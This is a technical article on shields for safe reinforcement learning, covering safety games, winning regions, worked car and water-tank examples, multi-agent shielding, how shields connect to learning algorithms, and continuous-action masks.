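If the road is blocked at one step and the car isn't braking at the next, the car has broken the rule, whatever it does afterwards. A formula is a safety specification if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy the formula. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety specification, because a car that hasn't arrived yet may still arrive later. Adding a deadline makes it one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes.

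In their university lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, Alechina and Logan give a simple grammar for safety formulas. It allows propositions and their negations, combined with "and", "or", X and G, but not F or U.

Software can translate any safety formula into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads the trace one step at a time and enters an error state as soon as a violation is final. For the braking rule, the automaton needs two other states, "free" and "brake due". It starts in "free" and moves to "brake due" when the road is blocked. If the car is not braking at the next step, the automaton enters the error state. If the car is braking, the automaton returns to "free" when the road is clear and otherwise stays in "brake due". The current state holds everything about the past that matters for the rule. A rule like "never collide" requires no memory, so one state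 besides the error state is enough.

### From the specification to a game

The abstraction is a second automaton. An observer function $f$ maps each state of the real environment to a label containing only the facts that the rules and the model use. The automaton reads these labels along with the agent's actions, and enters its own error state when it reads something the model rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues require that the real environment never drive the automaton into this error state. The abstraction may therefore allow behavior that never occurs in the real environment, but it must allow all behavior that does.

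This computation ignores how likely each transition is. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) keep every transition with a probability above zero and discard the probabilities, so a gust of wind that occurs once in a century counts as much as one that occurs every afternoon. Probabilistic shields avoid this by tolerating a small risk, but they give a weaker guarantee.

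The two automata then run in parallel, and each state of the combined system is a pair of their states. This system defines a two-player game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment chooses their outcomes from those the abstraction allows. The agent loses if the specification automaton ever enters its error state. Treating the environment as an opponent covers every allowed outcome, because an agent that can avoid the error state against the worst possible responses can avoid it against any others.

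Some states are already lost although nothing has gone wrong yet. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls them dangerous. An algorithm finds them by working backwards from the error states. Let $W_0$ be the set of all states that are not errors. Each round then keeps only

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, g \in W_k : \text{there is an action } a \text{ such that } \delta(g,a,e) \in W_k \text{ for every response } e \,\},$$

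where $\delta(g,a,e)$ is the state that follows when the agent plays $a$ in state $g$ and the environment responds with $e$. A state drops out if, whatever the agent does, the environment has a response that leads outside the current set. Its removal may expose other states in the next round. Since the game is finite, at some point a round removes nothing. This is the fixpoint, and the remaining set $W$ is the winning region.

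In each state of $W$, the shield permits those actions for which every possible response leads back into $W$. There is always at least one, because a state without one would have dropped out. (In the original definition, the environment first reveals a label and the agent then acts. The moves alternate in the same way, and only the start of a round differs.)

### A small game solved by hand

The car from the earlier example is again driving towards a parked van with no room to turn. At each step it brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates, up to a maximum of 3 cells per step. Braking or accelerating changes its speed by one cell per step before it moves. This time the road is wet, so whenever the car moves, it may slide one cell further than its speed would take it. The agent chooses the speed, and the environment determines whether the car slides. A state consists of the number of free cells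 ahead and the current speed, and the specification is $G\,\neg\text{collision}$.

The first round removes the states in which even braking may end in an immediate collision. At speed 2, the car brakes to speed 1 and then covers one or two cells, so it may hit the van if it has fewer than two free cells. At speed 3, it covers two or three cells after braking, so it may hit the van if it has fewer than three.

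The second round removes the state with speed 3 and four free cells. Braking there reduces the car's speed to 2 and leaves it two free cells, or one if it slides. The environment can choose the slide, and the first round already removed the state with speed 2 and one free cell. The second round also removes the state with speed 3 and three free cells, for the same reason. With five free cells, the car still has at least two when it reaches speed 2, so it can stop. The third round removes nothing, which leaves seven dangerous states in all. On a dry road, a car at speed 3 with four free cells could still stop.

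The winning region determines which actions the shield permits:

| Speed after the action | Cells covered at most | Free cells needed to avoid a collision in this step | Free cells needed to stay in the winning region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

The third column shows the result of checking only the current step. Suppose the car is at speed 2 with seven free cells. The one-step check lets it accelerate to speed 3, which leaves three or four free cells, and it may be unable to stop. The shield permits this acceleration only when at least nine cells are free, so the car must keep its current speed or brake.

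The last column is a list of preconditions on the current state. The algorithm looks ahead once, before the agent runs, and stores the result in a table. At run time, the shield looks up the current state in that table, as an ordinary mask would. These preconditions differ from hand-written ones because the number nine comes from a model of the car, and few people would have guessed it.

### The water tank

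Alshiekh and colleagues explain synthesis with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to keep the heating bill low, without knowing how energy use depends on the water level. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second at all times. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and to limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the specification is

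$$
\begin{aligned}
&G(\text{level} > 0) \;\land\; G(\text{level} < 100)\\
&\land\; G\big((\text{open} \land X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \land XXX\,\text{close}\big)\\
&\land\; G\big((\text{close} \land X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{open} \land XXX\,\text{open}\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The third part means that whenever the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now. The fourth part is the same rule for opening.

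The specification automaton must track the valve's setting and whether it has lasted for one second, two seconds, or three or more. The abstraction tracks the water level. Combining the two automata gives a game with 602 states, after merging all states where the specification has failed into one and all states where the abstraction has failed into another. This count is consistent with six valve histories times a hundred water levels, plus the two merged states.

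Most of the 602 states are winning. The resulting shield does not let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, and in the worst case 2 litres flow in each second while nothing flows out. Starting from 93 litres, the level can therefore reach 99, which the specification still allows, but starting from 94 it can reach 100, which is not allowed.

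A one-step check would let the agent open the valve at any level up to 97, because one second later the level is at most 99. But after opening it at 97, the agent must either leave the valve open and risk an overflow or close it and break the three-second rule. The limit of 93 follows only from the two rules together, and somebody writing preconditions by hand could easily miss it.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the level at which the agent may close the valve. A closed valve has to stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can flow out. The agent may therefore close it at 4, which leaves at least 1 litre, but not at 3. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

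Whether an action is permitted depends on the valve's recent history as well as the water level. At 50 litres, the agent may close a valve that has been open for a minute, but not one it opened a second ago. A mask based only on the current level cannot distinguish these cases, so the shield uses the specification automaton to track the valve's recent history.

### Correctness and minimal interference

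The proof of correctness is by induction on the steps of a run. The run starts in the winning region. In any state of this region, at least one action is permitted, so the shield cannot get stuck, and every permitted action leads to a state in the region. The run therefore never leaves it. The winning region contains no state in which the specification has failed while the abstraction still holds, so the specification automaton never enters its error state as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. The proof holds however the agent chooses among the permitted actions, so it covers both an untrained network that acts at random and a fully trained one.

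Correctness alone is easy to achieve for many tasks. For example, a shield can keep a car from hitting anything by never letting it move. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore also prove minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only when necessary. If the shield blocks an action $a$ after some sequence of events, then $a$ may lead to a state outside the winning region, from which the environment can force a violation using only moves that the abstraction allows.

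The proof constructs a second environment in which all moves allowed by the abstraction are equally likely. This environment is consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far. Because the specification is a safety specification, the forced violation takes only finitely many steps, each of which has positive probability in the new environment. Taking action $a$ there would therefore risk a violation no matter what the agent did afterwards. The shield cannot distinguish this environment from the real one, so it must block $a$.

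Interference is thus minimal only relative to the abstraction, and the real environment may be much more benign. If at least half a litre per second always flows out of the real tank, opening the valve at 94 litres is safe, but a shield computed for an outflow of zero will still block it. A shield computed from a vague model can be minimally interfering and still block almost every action.

Brorholt and colleagues state that, among all shields for a given model and safety specification, exactly one permits the most actions, and it is the union of all the others. If one shield permits braking in some state and another permits turning, a shield that permits both is still safe, because either action leads to a state from which the agent can stay safe. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, note that other kinds of specification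 lack this property, such as liveness, which requires that something good eventually happens. Suppose a robot has to reach a charging station and can get there by two routes. It will arrive if it always follows the same route, but if it may choose again at every step, it may keep turning back and never arrive.

### When the environment departs from the abstraction

The definition of the game contains a clause that limits what the proof is worth in practice. In a game state $(q, m)$, let $q$ be the state of the specification automaton and $m$ that of the abstraction. The game state counts as safe for the agent if

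$$q \neq \text{error} \quad\text{or}\quad m = \text{error}.$$

The first condition holds as long as the agent has broken no rule. The second holds once the environment has done something that the abstraction excludes. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all states where the second condition holds into a single "paradise state", from which the agent always wins, even if it has broken a rule.

If the tank springs a leak and the water falls faster than the model allows, the shield enters the paradise state as soon as it receives an observation that the abstraction rules out. Every action from there leads back to the same state, which belongs to the winning region, so the shield permits every action from then on. The agent may let the tank run dry or open the valve at 99 litres, and nothing in the construction makes the shield raise an alarm.

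Alshiekh and colleagues defend the clause by arguing that the agent only has to succeed in environments that match the abstraction. They have a point, because the opposite rule would make shields impossible. If departures counted as losses and the environment were free to make them, it could win from any state by doing something the model excludes, and the winning region would be empty. Alechina and Logan nevertheless call the clause a "debatable choice". It is reasonable as a convention for solving the game, but it seems best to decide separately what the finished system does after a departure. Entering the paradise state proves that the abstraction is wrong, so a program could respond by sounding an alarm or braking, although repairing the abstraction afterwards is harder.

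The proof also covers only the labels, not the actual water level. If a sensor reports 80 litres when the tank holds 98, the shield may let the agent open the valve.

### The cost of synthesis

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to its size, because the algorithm goes through each transition at most a fixed number of times. But the games get very large. Their size is at most the product of the sizes of the two automata, and each automaton can grow quickly.

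According to Alechina and Logan, the size of the specification automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. This is the worst case, and typical safety rules produce far smaller automata. The water tank's four-part formula seems to need only about six states.

The abstraction is usually the larger problem, since its size grows exponentially with the number of variables. Brorholt and colleagues study a line of cars in which each car must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the one in front. Each car's speed ranges from −10 to 20 metres per second in steps of 2, which gives 16 values. With distances counted in whole metres, two cars have roughly 16² × 200, or 51,000, combinations of speeds and distance. A third car multiplies this by 3,200, to about 164 million. The researchers tried to compute one shield for three cars but stopped after 12 hours, with less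 than 3 per cent of the work done.

Alshiekh and colleagues report much shorter times, at two seconds or less for the grid worlds, the water tank and a simulated car. The car shows how much time a good abstraction can save. It drives around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, and its full state is its position and heading. The shield's only input is which side of the car, if any, is less than 60 pixels from a wall. The car moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by up to 7.5 degrees, so a quarter turn takes 12 steps and 36 pixels of travel. A warning at 60 pixels therefore leaves enough room to turn, so the shield doesn't need the exact position.

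The model used to compute a shield can leave out features that don't affect safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the air temperature and the destination of a delivery drone as examples. If the destination could be any cell of a 20-by-20 grid, leaving it out would make the model 400 times smaller. The agent still needs to know where it is going, but it learns this from its rewards. Because the shield's model is smaller, engineers can often compute a shield for a task that is far too large for them to compute the best policy.

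Dropping a feature that does affect safety makes the shield more cautious. The outflow of the water tank presumably depends on how many people are taking a shower, but the abstraction leaves them out and allows any outflow between 0 and 1 litre at every step. The guarantee still holds because the real outflow is always within this range, but the shield has to account for combinations that may never occur. The same happens when engineers divide a continuous quantity, such as position, into cells. Corsi and colleagues cover the state space with a uniform grid and assume that any movement consistent with a cell is possible. A finer grid makes the shield less cautious, but halving the cell width in a six-dimensional system multiplies the number of cells by 64.

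*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that state-of-the-art methods can handle models with billions of states, but that real applications will probably need far more. Programs handle billions of states by storing sets of states in compressed form. Pranger and Könighofer's software still lists every state individually, which limits it to small models, but they plan to change this.

If the rules change while the system is running, computing a new shield each time may take too long. Corsi and colleagues consider a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. Preparing a shield for every combination of possible obstacles would take exponentially many computations, so they compute one shield per obstacle in advance and combine those that apply. Permitting only the actions that all of these shields permit can leave the system with no action later. In the water tank example, a shield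 for the level alone and a shield for the three-second rule alone would both permit opening the valve at 97 litres. One second later, the first may require closing the valve and the second keeping it open, so no action remains. The method therefore removes states without any permitted action, then the states that can no longer avoid them, and so on, which is the same backward computation on a smaller problem. In their experiments, this took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step and was up to five times as fast as starting from scratch.

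The robot also has to stay safe until the new shield is ready, so the method treats everything beyond the range of the robot's sensors as an obstacle. The current shield then keeps the robot inside the area it can see, and hands over to the next shield only when the robot is in that shield's winning region.

### Several agents

When several agents share an environment, the numbers of their possible states and actions multiply. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, could not compute a single shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. They therefore developed factored shields, each of which covers one block of cells and whichever agents are in it. An agent can cross into another block only if the shields on both sides allow it; otherwise it stays where it is. With four agents in a navigation task, factored shields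 prevented all collisions during 20,000 training episodes, whereas unshielded agents collided about 200 times in one layout and 14,000 times in another. The borders between blocks slowed the agents, which took between 4 and 17 per cent more steps than under a single shield on the four maps with two agents. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that such delays arise because a shield has no information about whether the neighbouring shield will let an agent in, so it keeps others away from a cell that is about to become free. Their own shields merge when agents come close to each other and split when they move apart. If all the agents gather in one place, the shields merge into a single large one. To keep the computation fast, the shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead. Brorholt and colleagues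 object that such a limit no longer guarantees safety for all time.

Brorholt and colleagues instead give each agent its own shield, which uses only that agent's observations. In the line of cars, a car can keep its distance from the car in front, but it cannot stop the car behind from running into it, and after a collision it is stuck and can no longer control any distance. No shield for a single car can rule this out, so the winning region is empty. They therefore compute each car's shield under the assumption that the car behind will not hit it. The last car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no such assumption. That shield guarantees that the last car will not hit the car in front, whose own shield can rely on this guarantee and provide the next one, and so on to the front of the line. The reasoning is not circular because each guarantee depends only on cars further back.

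The cars do not have to communicate while driving. For three cars and a maximum distance of 50 metres, this method took 3 seconds, compared with 78 minutes for a single shared shield. For the full 200 metres, it took 6.5 seconds. Because all the cars follow the same rules, the researchers could reuse the result for each of the nine controlled cars in a line of ten. The method depends on finding suitable guarantees and a suitable order for them, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art".

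## Connecting the shield to the learning algorithm

A finished shield is in effect a table of the permitted actions for each state in the winning region. Engineers can place it before or after the agent's choice of action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it isn't permitted. Both give the same safety guarantee, but they produce different training data, and some combinations of shield and learning algorithm learn badly.

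### Before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield works as an action mask. It is simple to add to PPO or deep Q-learning because both have masked versions, but according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it can be difficult to add to an algorithm without one.

In Q-learning, the mask has to restrict the update as well as the agent's choice. The update moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

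*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) restricts the maximum in the Q-learning target to actions $a'$ that are permitted in the next state $s'$. Otherwise, the target may use the value of an action that the agent can never take in $s'$, and no experience would correct that value.

A post-shield needs no change to the learning algorithm. It also works with a policy that has finished training, and it only has to find one safe action, whereas a pre-shield has to check them all. But it runs at every step, which is slow if it has to solve a logical problem each time instead of looking up the answer in a table. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured an overhead of 31 to 40 times for five trained navigation policies, although the shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of their actions.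 The policies were still unsafe without it, because a verification program found inputs that lead each of them to a collision, even though none had collided in 100 random trials. The researchers therefore determine in advance which inputs a policy is provably safe for, and run the shield only for the others. This suits a finished policy better than one in training, because every update would require a new proof.

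### Which action gets the reward

When a post-shield replaces an action, the environment responds to an action the agent did not propose. Suppose the car from the earlier example proposes to accelerate, but the shield makes it keep its speed, and the car earns a reward of 2 for the distance covered. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways of recording this step. The table shows the reward the learner assigns to each action, using an example penalty of 10.

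| Rule | "Accelerate" (proposed) | "Keep speed" (executed) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the proposal with the outcome | 2 | no update |
| Punish the proposal | 2 − 10 = −8 | no update |
| Credit only the executed action | no update | 2 |
| Punish the proposal and credit the executed action | −8 | 2 |

Alshiekh and colleagues always credit the executed action with the outcome, and they discuss two ways to treat the proposed action when the shield replaces it. If the shield replaces "accelerate" with "keep speed", punishing the proposal can teach the agent that accelerating is unsafe in that state without it ever hitting anything. They point out that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. If the learner instead credits the proposal with the outcome, the agent has no reason to avoid unsafe proposals, because "accelerate" now has the same effect as "keep speed" in that state. This does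 no harm while the shield is running, but under either rule the shield has to stay in place after training.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends assigning the reward to the executed action, since that action produced it. In Q-learning, however, this can leave the agent repeatedly proposing an action that the shield blocks. Suppose the shield always stops a car from accelerating in a given state, every step gives a reward of −1, and all estimates start at zero. The estimates for executed actions fall below zero, while the estimate for "accelerate" stays at zero because the car never accelerates. The agent therefore keeps proposing "accelerate" and getting the same replacement, and it tries other actions only through random exploration.

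Replacing actions also creates a difficulty for policy-gradient methods. PPO, for example, assumes that its data come from the current policy, but the shield may substitute an action that this policy would almost never choose.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the four rules on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms, two of them with discrete actions, and trained each ten times. On the drone task, penalising the proposed action gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and even a constant penalty helped. Crediting the executed action helped when the shield chose the nearest safe action, but hurt when it chose a safe action at random. The harm was most noticeable with PPO, which fits the explanation that the problem is data the policy would not have produced.

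### Ranked proposals

Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent propose several actions in order of preference. The shield executes the first safe one and chooses a different action only if none of them is safe. In Q-learning, the estimated values determine the order. If the ranking contains every action, the result is the same as with a pre-shield, because the agent always takes its highest-ranked safe action.

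A ranking can also speed up learning because the learner can update every rejected proposal in the same step. If there are three proposals and all are unsafe, it updates all three along with the action the shield chose.

### Convergence with a fixed shield

Some learning algorithms, such as Q-learning with a table of values, provably find an optimal policy in any finite MDP, given enough experience. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the environment and the shield as a single MDP to show that such a proof also applies to a shielded agent.

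Each state of this joint process is a pair $(s,q)$ of an environment state and a shield state. With a pre-shield, the joint process has the same transitions as before, but offers only the permitted actions. With a post-shield, let $\kappa(b \mid s,q,a)$ be the probability that the shield executes $b$ when the agent proposes $a$. This is 1 for $b = a$ if $a$ is permitted. The transition probabilities are then

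$$P'\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big) = \sum_{b\,:\,\delta(q,f(s),b)=q'} \kappa(b \mid s,q,a)\,P(s' \mid s,b),$$

where $f(s)$ is the label the shield reads and $\delta$ gives the shield's next state. These probabilities depend only on the current pair and the proposal, so the joint process is an MDP, and the existing proofs apply to it without change.

The argument requires the replacement rule $\kappa$ to stay the same over time. The rule may be random, but the proof no longer applies if engineers revise the shield during training. The agent must also observe the shield's state. In the water tank, the command "close" has different effects depending on how long the valve has been open, so an agent that sees only the water level does not face an MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues drop this requirement when the safety rule needs no memory and the current environment state determines the abstraction's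 state.

Even when a learning algorithm's convergence proof still holds with a shield, it guarantees convergence only to the best policy that the shield allows. Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms have no convergence proof.

Crediting the outcome to the action the agent proposed, even when the shield replaced it, exactly matches the combined process of environment and shield. Penalizing replaced proposals changes the rewards, but in principle it does not lower the return the agent can reach, because the agent can always propose the best permitted action itself. If penalties lead to worse policies in practice, the cause must be how the agent learns or which policies it can represent.

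### When the update uses the wrong policy

Some shields reject an unsafe action and resample from the agent's policy until they get a safe one. The replacement actions then change whenever the policy is updated, so the environment and shield together no longer form a fixed process. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* that learning with this design can converge to a poor policy even when the shield has perfect safety information.

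Let $\pi$ be the network's policy, and $m(s)$ the total probability it gives to permitted actions in state $s$. Redrawing until an action is permitted rescales the probabilities as a mask does, which gives the shielded policy $\pi^+(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)/m(s)$ for permitted actions. The data come from $\pi^+$, but the usual update follows the gradient of $\log \pi$, as in naive masking. When one policy collects data for training another, it normally has to try every action that the trained policy might take. Yang and colleagues point out that a shield violates this condition by design.

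Suppose an agent learns from raw returns while repeatedly choosing among two permitted actions, with returns of −1 and −3, and a forbidden third action. Taking a permitted action lowers its logit because the return is negative. The forbidden action never receives a negative return, so its probability under $\pi$ rises towards 1. From then on, each permitted action's logit falls at a rate proportional to the size of its negative return and to how often the agent takes it. The two logits fall at the same rate when the agent takes the −1 action three times as often as the −3 action. The agent therefore ends up with an average return of −1.5, although always taking the −1 action would give −1. The number of draws needed to find a permitted action also keeps growing.

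The size of the problem depends on the learning signal. For permitted actions, the correct gradient and the one actually used differ by a single term:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi^+(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log m(s).$$

The last term is the same for every action in a state, so, as with naive masking, it cancels on average if the learner uses accurate advantages. The objection is therefore most serious for raw returns, inaccurate advantage estimates and PPO's probability ratios.

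Several designs avoid the mismatch:

- A pre-shield with correct masking uses $\pi^+$ both to choose actions and to compute the update.
- A post-shield with a fixed replacement rule avoids it if the learner records the proposal, because the proposals do come from $\pi$.
- Q-learning can learn from actions that another policy chose, so it may credit the executed action, provided that the maximum in its target covers only permitted actions.
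- Yang and colleagues make the shield a differentiable function of the policy's probabilities and follow the gradient of $\log \pi^+$.

They state that their method converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect. But the policy gradient theorem they cite shows only that the updates move in a direction that improves the policy, which in general leads to a local optimum.

In three simulated games, with perfect sensors and five runs per setting, their agents committed 25.7 per cent fewer violations than agents with a rejecting shield and earned 4.8 per cent more. The method also adds a separate loss for unsafe policies, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the mismatch.

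### When shields speed up learning

In Alshiekh and colleagues' first grid world, a robot on a 9 by 9 grid had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. The robot used tabular Q-learning. With a post-shield, three ranked proposals and a penalty for corrected actions, it learned faster than without a shield. With no shield but a large penalty for violations, it never reached the full reward.

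In a second, 15-by-9 grid, the robot also had to avoid an opponent that circled the centre. Only the version with three ranked proposals and no penalty found the shortest route. The versions with a penalty or a single proposal settled on a longer one. This contradicts the later finding by Krasowski and colleagues that penalties help, though Alshiekh and colleagues don't state how many runs they did.

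Their simulated car learned with a deep Q-network that chose among eight headings. With a shield and no penalty it never crashed and learned faster, whereas without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, all agents found the best policy, but those with a shield needed much less time. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing too early without any divers on board. It prevented all violations of these two rules but did not affect the score.

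*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a harder test, in which a drone has to deliver a package in a grid world with buildings while a second drone may try to collide with it. The shield treats the second drone as the opponent in the safety game. The agent learned with the masked version of PPO, using standard settings and a pre-shield. It received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for each violation and a small penalty for each step. On average over five runs, the agent without a shield eventually learned to avoid collisions and received about as much reward as the shielded agent, but the shielded agent reached that level in a fraction of the time and never collided.

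According to the article, avoiding the second drone was the difficult part of the task, and the shield had already solved it. The agent only had to find a short route. The experiment therefore shows how much training a good model can save, rather than how well the agent learns from experience. Shields also help when rewards are rare, because they keep the agent in states from which it can still succeed. Seaquest probably showed no gain because running out of oxygen is only one of many ways to lose, and the shield did not protect the agent from enemies.

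A shield can also slow learning. An agent that never sees an unsafe state may learn less about its task. A post-shield that often replaces the agent's actions also keeps the agent from trying what it chose, and can make it harder to tell which action led to a reward. Choosing replacements close to the proposed actions reduces both of these effects.

### Continuous actions

When an action consists of one or more continuous values, such as an acceleration, a shield can't list the permitted actions and has to describe them as a region. In the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues, the counterpart of the winning region is called a control invariant set. An action is safe if every state the system could reach in the next step, given disturbances within fixed bounds, lies in this set.

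Suppose a car can choose any acceleration from −1 (full braking) to 1, and in its current state everything up to 0.2 is safe. The table compares three ways of enforcing this limit:

| Method | Proposal 0.1 | Proposal 0.3 | Proposal 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction to the safe set | −0.19 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| Projection to the nearest safe action | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Backup controller (full braking) | 0.1 | −1 | −1 |

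Restriction maps the whole range of actions into the safe part, so it can change actions the agent proposes even when they are already safe. The other two methods are post-shields, which leave safe proposals unchanged.

A backup controller is a simple controller that engineers have verified as safe beforehand. The program checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe after the proposed action. If so, the program allows the action, and otherwise the backup takes over immediately. The program never has to compute the whole safe set, so according to Krasowski and colleagues, this is the only workable option when time is short and the situation is complex. The disadvantage is that the agent gets a lot of experience with the backup's actions and little with other safe ones.

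### Masks for continuous actions

The first mask of Krasowski and colleagues could only handle box-shaped safe sets, with a separate range for each component of the action. A box is often a poor fit for the safe actions. For example, a drone with two rotors turns when their thrusts differ, so the safe thrust for one depends on the other. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) extended masking to convex sets, which have no holes or dents, and tested three masks.

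Their ray mask, which produced the first row of the table above, moves each action along a straight line towards the centre $c$ of the safe set:

$$a^r = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)}\,(a - c).$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{all}}$ are the distances from $c$ to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the full range, measured in the direction of $a$. The formula maps different proposals to different executed actions and doesn't contain the network's parameters. The gradient of the log-probability is therefore the same for the proposal and the executed action, so the usual PPO update remains correct.

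The generator mask describes the safe set as $c + G\beta$, where $G$ is a matrix and each entry of $\beta$ lies between −1 and 1. The network outputs $\beta$, so every output gives a safe action. The distributional mask most resembles a discrete action mask, because it sets the probability density to zero outside the safe set and rescales the rest. The correct gradient then includes the derivative of the rescaling factor, the counterpart of $m(s)$ above. Stolz and colleagues could not compute this derivative and treated the factor as a constant, which reintroduces the policy mismatch. They suspect this is why the agent learned slightly less well with this mask.

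PPO was trained ten times per setting on four tasks: steering a point around an obstacle, stabilising a drone in two and in three dimensions, and making a simulated walker move within a power limit. The table shows average returns after training. "Random replacement" replaces a forbidden action with a random permitted one.

| Method | Obstacle | Drone, 2D | Drone, 3D | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
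| No mask | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

Replacement did as well as the masks on the drone tasks but much worse on the other two. The walker's score without a mask is a poor measure of learning, because the episode ended as soon as the agent exceeded the power limit, and more than 92 per cent of possible actions do so. Without any limit, PPO scored slightly higher than the ray mask but nearly always used forbidden actions. On the walker task, the generator and ray masks took 1.6 and 2.7 times as long to compute as plain PPO. The distributional mask took about 170 times as long, so the researchers left it out.

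In the earlier benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, random replacement beat both masking and projection on the 2D drone, averaged over all five algorithms. With the better masks, it no longer has that advantage.

### Projection and the loss of information

Projection solves a small optimization problem at every step to find the safe action closest to the agent's proposal, but it discards information about the proposal. In the car example, proposals of 0.3 and 0.9 both become 0.2 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn that 0.3 was nearly right. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

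One way to train with a projection is to treat it as part of the environment and record the action the policy proposed. Another is to make it the last layer of the policy and compute the gradient through it. The best attainable return is the same either way. For algorithms that sample actions from the policy and learn only a value for each state, such as the actor-critic method A2C, even the individual updates are identical.

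The two differ for algorithms like TD3, whose policy outputs a single action and improves it by following the slope of a learned value function $Q(s,a)$. If the projection is part of the environment, the true value function is flat beyond the border of the safe set, because all proposals there have the same outcome, but errors in the learned value function may still leave some slope. If the projection is part of the policy, the slope towards the border is exactly zero, however inaccurate the value function is, because changing the proposal doesn't change the executed action. For example, moving the proposal from 0.3 to 0.31 leaves the executed action at 0.2.

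The remedy is to penalise the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. If the executed action is 0.2 and the penalty's weight is 1, a proposal of 0.3 is penalised by 0.01 and one of 0.9 by 0.49, so training again pushes the agent towards the safe set. Adding the penalty to the policy's loss can move proposals only as far as the set's border. Markgraf and colleagues instead train a second value function to predict future penalties, which can also move the policy further inside.

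They tested these variants on a pendulum, a drone, a navigation task and the heating of a building, with seven training runs each. With TD3 and no penalty, projection in the environment clearly did better on all tasks except the pendulum, and several runs with projection in the policy failed to converge. With the best of four penalty weights, at least one variant with projection in the policy matched or beat projection in the environment. Projection in the policy also took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

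With A2C, penalties improved the results on three tasks and slightly worsened them in navigation, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles. A policy that randomly varies its actions will often overshoot the border there, so a penalty pushes it away from the best path. The same effect may explain the longer routes in the grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, where the agent also explored at random.

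Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a suitable formulation already exists. Small numerical errors sometimes left their optimization problem without a solution, so they needed a backup controller. Projected actions also lie on the border of the safe set, which often leaves fewer safe actions in the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, the agent had almost no safe actions left. They suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the border instead.

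## Shields that limit the probability of harm

A worst-case shield treats every possible accident as certain. This works as long as the agent can always retreat to a state where nothing can go wrong. But suppose a drone's motors have a one-in-a-million chance of cutting out each second. In the safety game, the environment can trigger this failure as soon as the drone is in the air. The winning region then contains only states in which the drone is on the ground, so the shield never lets it take off.

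In such cases, safety has to mean that harm is unlikely. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a middle ground between assuming that sensors and actuators never fail, which is too optimistic, and assuming that they always fail, which is too pessimistic to be useful. An early version of the probabilistic shield appeared in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), which used probabilistic model checking to compute the risk of harm from a model.

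### Threshold and horizon

A probabilistic shield has two parameters, a risk threshold $\varepsilon$ and a horizon $h$. It permits an action if the agent, by acting as safely as possible afterwards, can keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps at or below $\varepsilon$.

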